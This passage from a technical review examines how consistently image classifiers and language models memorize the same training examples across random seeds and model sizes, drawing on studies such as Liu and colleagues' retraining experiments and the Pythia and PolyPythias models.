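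This does not necessarily contradict Lukasik's finding that many pictures' memorization scores change a good deal with model size, because the two experiments measure different things. Kwok and colleagues used scores computed on training pictures during training, which miss the effect of size on memorization. In Lukasik's experiments, the distribution of the average probability of the correct label during training had a single peak at every depth from 8 to 56 layers and did not show the crowding toward both ends. Prediction depth also missed this effect, giving similar, very high values to the pictures whose memorization changed most and to those whose memorization changed least.

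The significance test also does not measure how much runs differ. It compares one network's average over 20 seeds with another's. If a larger network left every average unchanged but halved the spread between its runs, the test would show no change in difficulty.

More recent work on seeds has not filled this gap. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) tests whether different runs tend to forget the same training pictures when networks are fine-tuned on retinal scans and on photographs of birds. Across ten seeds with the same training set, the correlation between runs was between 0.37 and 0.59, well below the 0.89 that Toneva and colleagues reported for forgetting counts on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different networks and measures, so the difference doesn't show that fine-tuning makes forgetting less repeatable.

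The paper also corrects an error that could occur in any comparison across subsets. An earlier version matched pictures between runs by their position in the training list. Each run had its own random split, so the same position usually held different pictures in different runs, and the correlation came out near zero. Matching by file name raised it to between 0.35 and 0.53.

### Models trained on images and captions

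Networks that learn from captions have no fixed list of labels, so the ordinary memorization score does not apply to them. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) defines a different score for CLIP, which learns to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. The score is based on alignment, which is how much closer a picture and its caption are to each other than to unrelated captions and pictures. A pair's score is its alignment in a model that trained on the pair, minus its alignment in a model that did not.

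Their standard model, built on ViT-Base and trained on COCO's captioned photographs, had an average score of 0.438 on the pairs that only one of the two models had seen. In a further test, they gave 500 of 5,000 such pairs wrong captions. Those pairs averaged 0.586, against 0.440 for the others. Wrong captions thus act much like wrong labels, and atypical pictures rank next. Removing the wrongly captioned and atypical pairs from training improved the model, which is consistent with the gain from distillation.

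The score is a difference between similarities, not probabilities, so one can't put it into 2m(1−m), and a higher average in a larger model would not give a rate of disagreement. Each score also comes from only one pair of models, one trained with the example and one without, so one can't separate the effect of the example from the effect of the seed.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains many seeds at each of several network sizes and reports how often the runs disagree on each example. Lukasik and colleagues come closest. The held-out predictions of their 400 networks per size would be enough to calculate label disagreement for each picture and count how many pictures the networks agree on more as they grow, like the telephone, and how many they agree on less, like the shark. Separating the effect of the seed from that of the training subset would require a second network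 on each subset, or 800 per size. For the seven CIFAR-100 depths, that is 5,600 networks, fewer than the 8,000 or so that Feldman and Zhang trained for CIFAR-100 and MNIST together.

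## Language models: which passages are memorized, and which errors are shared

If two runs of an image classifier both fit every training label, they agree on the whole training set. Large language models rarely fit their training data this closely. They learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text, and training often passes over the text only once. For example, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. A model like this can reproduce some of its training passages but not others, and two runs can reproduce different ones.

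Language models from different training runs disagree on their training text because there is so much of it and they see it only once. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models repeatedly on a much smaller collection of about 103 million tokens. After enough passes, the models predicted more than 90% of the training tokens correctly. Runs trained this way would rarely disagree on their training text.

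A model has memorized a training passage verbatim if it reproduces the passage word for word when given its beginning. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues call a string k-extractable if it occurs in the training data and the model generates it when prompted with the k tokens before it. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Liu and colleagues did the same with 25 tokens and the next 25. Both groups used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so each trained model either reproduces a passage or doesn't. A passage's per-example error rate ε is therefore the fraction of training runs that fail to reproduce it, and two runs differ on it with probability 2ε(1−ε), just as they do on a held-out picture.

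Extractability captures only one part of Feldman's memorization score, because it leaves out what a model would produce if it had never seen the passage. Most models can continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" without having memorized any particular page. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that extractability measures memorization fairly only if a model that had not seen the passage would fail the test. That assumption is reasonable for long, complex passages but weaker for short or predictable ones. Biderman and colleagues also use the term "memorization score", but for the share of the 32 tokens that the model gets right.

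### Five runs without the memorized passages

Liu and colleagues tested what happens without the passages by removing them and training again:

1. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.
2. They prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document and listed the documents for which it produced the next 25 exactly. For the model with 1.6 billion parameters, the list had 151,598 passages.
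3. They deleted from the training data every 50-token stretch that had n consecutive tokens in common with a listed passage. With n = 50, this removes only exact copies, while smaller values also remove partial matches.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and tested it on the same list.

They repeated the last step five times for three values of n. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

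| Matching tokens needed for deletion | Text kept | Listed passages still completed, average of five runs | Run 1's completions that run 2 repeated | Run 1's completions that all five runs made | Listed passages that exactly one of runs 1 and 2 completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (exact copies) | 99.95% | 62,271 (41%) | 82% | 56% | 16% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 12,029 (7.9%) | 74% | 49% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 4,073 (2.7%) | 85% | 68% | 0.9% |

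The number of completed passages was fairly stable, ranging from 60,035 to 66,077 with exact copies removed. Liu and colleagues describe the 82% overlap between runs as "not very high", but whether it is low depends on the comparison. If every listed passage had been equally likely to be completed, run 2 would have repeated only 42% of run 1's completions, and all five runs would have had about 1,800 passages in common, rather than the 34,185 they actually had. If each passage had been certain to be completed or certain not to be, the overlap would have been 100%.

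The runs seem to have a stable core of passages in common. Run 2 completed 82% of the passages that run 1 completed. Run 3 completed 86% of those that the first two had both completed, run 4 completed 89% of what was left, and run 5 completed 91%. Each new run removed fewer passages than the one before, but the fifth still removed 9% of the remaining passages, so five runs are too few to determine the size of the core.

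The arithmetic used to bound the number of seed-sensitive CIFAR-10 pictures also applies to these passages. Runs 1 and 2 differed on 24,827 passages, so the sum of ε(1−ε) over the list is about half that, or 12,400. Each passage contributes at most 0.25, so at least about 49,700 passages, a third of the list, must have an ε strictly between 0 and 1.

The counts also vary too much between runs for each passage to be completed independently of the others. Independence would give a standard deviation of about 110 completions, the square root of 12,400, but the observed value was about 2,200. Jordan found almost no excess variation of this kind for CIFAR-10 pictures after long training. One plausible reason for the difference is that many of the passages come from the same templates. The completed passages include dozens of near-identical study-guide citations, pages about the history of a surname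 and captions for slide presentations, so a run that learns a template slightly better would complete many of them at once. Some runs may also simply memorize more than others, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### What the runs were completing

A model can complete a passage that was not in its training data if the data contained a similar one. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for near-duplicates of a few randomly chosen passages and found some for every passage. For example, a sentence from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution got past the exact-match filter because other pages quoted it with small changes in wording or punctuation.

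Stricter filters left a different kind of passage. With n = 5, which deleted 31% of all the text, a single run still completed 1.1% of the list, mostly alphabets, multiplication tables and numbered headings. Liu and colleagues checked in three ways whether these were patterns that any competent model can continue. Consistent with this, an older model of the same design, trained on different data, completed a larger share of the passages that survived the stricter filters.

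Overlap between runs may have been lowest for the middle filter, n = 20, because a run often has to piece a passage together from partial copies, and a small difference in the weights could determine whether it succeeds. With n = 10, much of the remaining text is predictable, so the runs agree. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They did show that models can piece text together in this way. They took recent texts that the models had almost certainly never seen, made 2,000 altered copies of each, and fine-tuned existing models on the copies. In one version, random tokens replaced about half of each copy. Even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, reproduced the original word for word. Larger models generally succeeded more often with the same altered copies.

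None of the five retrained runs saw exact copies of the listed passages in training, so the table measures held-out disagreement. It also shows that extractability overstates memorization in Feldman's sense. The runs completed 41% of the list without training on exact copies, so the average memorization score of these passages can't be above 0.59, even if every run that trained on them could complete them. Near-duplicates count as "other data" in this calculation, as near-duplicate photographs did in the CIFAR-100 experiments.

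Liu and colleagues wanted to know what happens to a fixed list of passages, so they did not train several runs on the unfiltered data. As a result, they could not measure how much two ordinary runs differ in which passages they memorize. The overlap is probably higher for passages with many copies in the data, but the experiment did not measure this.

### Tests of whether a text was in the training data

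Disagreement between runs matters when testing whether a company trained a model on a particular text. A common test is to prompt the model with the beginning of the text and see whether it produces the rest. If the passage is long and complex enough, a correct completion seems unlikely to be an accident.

The result of such a test depends partly on the seed. In the experiment with exact copies removed, two runs gave different results on 16% of the listed passages, or 0.9% with n = 10. Every positive result there is a false positive if "in the training data" means an exact copy. These rates apply to passages that an earlier model had already completed. Most texts would presumably fail the test in every run, so runs would disagree less often on typical text.

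A positive result also depends on what counts as the same text. If someone's article appears in the training data with a few words changed, calling the result a false positive seems odd, and Liu and colleagues argue that no single value of n matches the ordinary meaning of having trained on a text. Under any definition, a model that fails to complete a passage might have completed it if trained with another seed, so a negative result from one run is weak evidence that the text was absent. These experiments don't show whether statistical tests that use the model's probabilities instead of its exact output are more or less stable across seeds.

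### Near misses and rounding errors

Some of the disagreement between runs could come from the requirement that passages be reproduced exactly. If one run reproduces a passage and another gets a single comma wrong, the runs count as disagreeing, although they have retained nearly the same text. In Liu and colleagues' first run with exact copies removed, the model completed 40% of the listed passages exactly. Allowing up to five token edits raised this to 54%, and allowing ten raised it to 61%.

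Even a single trained model may not give the same result twice. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) sampled passages from a published list of sequences that certain models had memorized, but could not reproduce 10% to 20% of them from the same models. Only a small fraction of the tokens were wrong, so they suspect small numerical differences between their hardware and software and those used to make the original list.

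A small error rate per token is enough to cause this, because a model must get 32 tokens in a row right, and after one wrong token the rest are usually wrong too. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, about 15% of the passages would fail (1 − 0.995³²).

This is the same problem as measurement noise in difficulty labels, where most of the apparent effect of the seed also appeared when one model was retested. The failure rate Eichin and colleagues found is about as large as the 18% of run 1's completions that run 2 did not repeat, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because Liu and colleagues presumably tested all their runs with the same software. Still, a study that compares lists of memorized passages from different runs should first test one model twice, ideally on two kinds of hardware, and compare the results.

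### Larger models memorize more, and mostly the same passages

Larger models complete more passages from the same training text. Liu and colleagues' models with 304 million, 774 million, 1.6 billion and 2.8 billion parameters completed 76,648, 116,270, 151,598 and 175,813 passages, respectively. The largest model had about nine times as many parameters as the smallest and completed 2.3 times as many passages. When each model was retrained without exact copies of the passages it had completed, it still completed 48%, 40%, 40% and 41% of them, respectively, so the share hardly changed beyond the smallest size.

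The image classifiers in the size experiments behaved differently, with an average memorization score that fell slightly once they could fit CIFAR-100. None of these language models comes close to fitting 33.6 billion tokens, so additional capacity probably still goes partly into memorizing more.

Biderman and colleagues asked whether the passages a small model memorizes predict which ones a larger model will memorize. They used Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

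| Parameters | Passages this model memorized that the 12-billion model also memorized | Passages the 12-billion model memorized that this model also memorized | Number memorized, relative to the 12-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% | 21% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% | 43% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% | 60% |
| 2.8 billion | 90.9% | 65.8% | 72% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% | 90% |

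The largest model had about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest and memorized about five times as many passages, including nearly all of those the smallest memorized. A large model may therefore memorize somebody's address, for example, even if a small one did not, and Biderman and colleagues advise against relying on small models to predict what a large one will memorize.

These comparisons between sizes include an unknown amount of ordinary variation between runs. Of the passages memorized by either the 6.9-billion-parameter or the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, 72% were memorized by both. The overlap between Liu's runs 1 and 2, which were the same size, was 67%. The experiments differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, since the Pythia models had trained on the passages and Liu's runs had not trained on exact copies. Still, the difference between neighboring sizes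 could be mostly due to seed. Two Pythia models of the same size but with different data orders might even overlap less than two neighboring sizes that saw the same order.

The set of memorized passages also changes during a single run. Among the first 23 million training sequences, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized half of its final set after seeing 16% of the data. By the end of training, it had lost 8% of what it had memorized at that point. In the last 14% of training, it lost about 6% of its memorized passages and gained passages that made up about 8% of the final set. If language models behave like the classifiers of voice-assistant requests, the passages gained or lost late in training would be the most likely to differ between seeds.

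### Whether larger models memorize faster

Tirumala and colleagues measured how often a model sees its training text before it predicts a given share of the tokens correctly. On a collection of 103 million tokens, larger models needed fewer passes to reach 90%, even with the learning rate fixed. They also memorized more before their performance on held-out text first got worse, which the researchers treated as the start of overfitting. When models had to fill in masked words, smaller ones memorized faster at first, but larger ones overtook them somewhere between 60% and 70% accuracy.

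This measure counts a token as memorized whenever the model's top guess is correct, even for an easily predicted word such as the "of" in "the United States of America". Larger models are better at language in general, so some of their advantage may not come from memorizing the text. The result on masked words makes it less likely that general language ability explains the whole advantage, because the order of the model sizes changed with the target accuracy.

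Eichin and colleagues found no sign that larger Pythia models memorize faster, but they agree that larger models forget less. The two groups measured different things. For each model, Eichin and colleagues followed a sample of 32 passages of each type that the finished model could reproduce. A small model's sample contains mostly the easiest passages to memorize, while a large model's also includes harder ones. Comparing how quickly models learn their own samples therefore favors small models and may hide a real effect of size.

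Lesci and colleagues avoid both problems by estimating memorization as the effect of training on a passage. They use a method from economics called difference-in-differences. For a batch of text that the model trains on at step g, they calculate the effect at a later step c as

The quantity is the change in the model's performance on the batch from just before step g to step c, minus the change in its performance on held-out text over the same period.

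Suppose, as an invented example, that the average log-probability of the batch rises by 0.08 and that of the held-out text rises by 0.05. The model would have improved by about 0.05 on any text, so the remaining 0.03 is memorization. Lesci and colleagues applied this procedure to about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, at 96 points in the training of each Pythia model. The method assumes that, without training on the batch, both log-probabilities would have changed by the same amount.

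The estimated effect of training on a batch was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. In the smallest, with 70 million parameters, no memorization persisted after the step when the model saw the batch. In the others, some of the initial effect disappeared over about the next 25,000 steps, and the rest remained fairly constant. The profile of this effect over the whole of training was also similar across model sizes. The correlation with the 12-billion-parameter model's profile was 0.80 for the 410-million model and 0.94 for the 6.9-billion model, but only 0.24 for the 70-million model.

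The high correlations are consistent with the low recall that Biderman and colleagues found. A profile describes how much a model memorizes from batches at different points in training, averaged over many passages. A small model can predict that amount well without predicting which passages the large model will reproduce.

### Data order and the number of copies

The seed of a language-model run usually determines the order of the data, so if order affects memorization, runs with different seeds would differ in what they memorize. Lesci and colleagues found that order does affect memorization. Training on a batch had a stronger immediate effect early in training, when the learning rate was high. But by the end of the first pass over the data, many early batches had left no detectable trace, and the models had memorized the most recent batches best. The researchers think large early updates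 overwrite what the model learned from earlier batches, while small late updates preserve more of it.

This suggests that, across seeds, a run will remember a passage better if the passage appears near the end of training than if it appears near the beginning. But the evidence is indirect, because Lesci and colleagues compared batches at different positions in one run per model size and did not retrain a model on reordered data. The learning rate also fell on a fixed schedule, so position and learning rate changed together.

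An earlier study of the same models had found that a passage's position in training did not affect whether a model memorized it. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from the different measures and statistical methods. Duplicated passages are another possible reason. The earlier study looked at passages that a model reproduces word for word, many of which occur repeatedly in the training data. If the copies are scattered through the data, every training order places some of them early and some late, so the position of any one copy hardly matters. Lesci and colleagues used models trained on data without duplicates, where position should matter more.

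Eichin and colleagues call a memorized passage "recited" if it occurs more than five times in the training data and "recollected" if it occurs at most five times. They compared both kinds with passages that the models had not memorized, again split by number of copies.

Their method estimates how a weight update affects the model's loss on a particular passage. Alignment measures how closely the update from training on a passage matches the direction that lowers the loss on that passage, with 1 being a perfect match. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for those the model didn't memorize. Memorized passages thus seem to be those the model learns efficiently when it trains on them.

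Recited and recollected passages differed more in how other training data affected them. For most of training, updates from other text tended to raise the loss on recited passages, mainly by changing the lower layers. The effect on recollected passages was close to zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited passages need many copies because the model has to keep relearning them. Other training data and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had weaker effects in larger models, which would explain why those models forget less.

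This analysis is limited by the public Pythia checkpoints, which don't include the optimizer's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues estimated part of it and left another part out. They also inserted the passages into simulated batches instead of finding when the model actually saw them.

A recited passage resembles a typical picture, because its many copies should give every run a similar chance to learn it. A recollected passage is closer to Feldman's singletons. The model has few chances to learn it, and whether it succeeds may depend on when the passage appears and on the weights at that moment. If the conclusion about forgetting is right, a run that learns such a passage will probably keep it. Runs with different seeds should therefore agree on most recited passages and differ more on recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues studied one run per size, so they could not compare seeds.

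### Fifty runs that could test this

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released the models that such a comparison needs. They trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters again with nine new seeds each. Together with the original five, this makes 50 runs, or ten at each size, and about 7,000 new saved checkpoints. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the batches. The researchers mention memorization as a use for the models but did not study it themselves.

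With ten runs at one size, one could count how many runs reproduce each passage. A passage with an ε of 0.5 would have only about a 0.2% chance of being reproduced by all ten runs or by none, so borderline passages would be easy to identify. Passages that a run rarely reproduces would be harder to find, since one with a 5% chance per run has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten runs. But the share of passages on which two runs differ can be calculated without estimating ε for each passage, and ten runs give 45 pairs to calculate it from. Doing the same at each size would show directly whether larger models differ more or less in which passages they memorize. This experiment is also missing for image classifiers.

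The training software shuffles the documents, joins them together and cuts the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so runs with different seeds train on different sequences. Biderman and colleagues tested the first 64 tokens of each sequence, which in another run could lie in the middle of a sequence or be split between two. Matching sequences across runs by their position in the list would compare unrelated text, the same error that the study of retinal scans had to correct. A fair test would take passages from the documents and give every run the same prompts.

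The largest released model has 410 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models, and two of its ten runs were outliers whose loss jumped during training and whose final accuracy was lower. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the data, so the runs can't show which matters more. Small size should be less of a problem for counting memorized passages, since even the original 70-million-parameter model memorized about a fifth as many as the 12-billion-parameter one.

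### How often runs agree on test questions

van der Wal and colleagues did measure how often runs with different seeds give the same answers to multiple-choice questions. They compared each run with the original one using Cohen's κ, which adjusts agreement for chance on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the error consistency of image classifiers. If p is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance, then

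κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

On questions with four options that the runs choose about equally often, c is 0.25. Two runs with a κ of 0.5 then agree on 62.5% of the questions and disagree on 37.5%.

Agreement was highest, at a κ of about 0.7, after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. It then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. At the peak, the runs' answers were barely better than guesses, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs began by choosing the same wrong answers. Runs can therefore agree closely while being inaccurate, as they do on mislabeled pictures.

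Accuracy differed little between seeds. On four tests in which all the models did better than guessing, the only runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size were the two unstable runs of the 410-million-parameter model.

Calibrated runs with a disagreement rate of 37.5% would have an accuracy of 62.5%. Runs that disagree on 37.5% of the questions but get more than 37.5% wrong must make many of the same mistakes. The 0.5 figure is a rough level across models from 14 to 410 million parameters, so it doesn't show whether agreement rises with model size.

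### Errors that different models have in common

Comparisons between different models, such as two from separate companies, are weaker evidence about the effect of random seeds. The models differ in data, architecture and fine-tuning as well as in their random choices, and any of these can cause a difference between them. They may also have trained on overlapping web text, which would make them agree for reasons unrelated to the stability of training.

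For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows whether the model saw a given test question in training. Searching the training data for exact copies would not settle this, since Liu and colleagues showed that models can reproduce text after seeing only altered copies of it. If two models give the same answer, they may have reasoned similarly, or both may have seen the question.

Mistakes in the answer key can also make better models look more alike. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the official answer to 30 of them is wrong. For simplicity, suppose also that all models give the true answer to those 30 and are marked wrong. On the other 970, two weak models each make independent errors 40% of the time, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. Both are marked wrong on about 185 questions in total, and they give the same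 answer on 44% of those. If two strong models instead make errors on 2% of the 970, both are marked wrong on about 30 questions in total, and they give the same answer on 99% of those.

In this example, the strong models' errors are no more alike than the weak models' errors on questions where the answer key is correct. The strong models make so few real mistakes that nearly all the errors counted against them come from mistakes in the key. Guo's results on ImageNet suggest that this effect occurs with images. Anyone who finds that more capable language models make more similar errors has to rule out this effect before concluding that the models themselves are converging.

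### Asking one model again and training a new one

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the resulting variation is easy to confuse with the effect of the random seed used in training. Sampling several answers from one model measures only how much that model's answers vary, so measuring the seed's effect requires training again with different seeds.

The formula that separated the effect of the seed from that of the training subset works here too. If q is the probability that a particular run answers a question correctly in one attempt, two answers from different runs differ in correctness more often than two answers from the same run, on average by

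2Var(q),

where Var(q) is the variance of q between runs. This difference is the seed's own contribution.

| Chance of a correct answer | Two answers from the same run differ | Two answers from different runs differ | Seed's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in every run | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% in half of the runs, 20% in the other half | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 100% in half of the runs, 0% in the other half | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

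A study that draws one answer from each of two runs would find the same disagreement rate, 0.50, in all three cases. Distinguishing them requires several answers from each run. Greedy decoding removes randomness in word choice, which makes the overlaps that Liu and Biderman measured easier to interpret, but it also hides how close a run was to giving a different answer. In the first case in the table, one run might rank the right answer barely above the wrong one, and the next run might rank the wrong one first.
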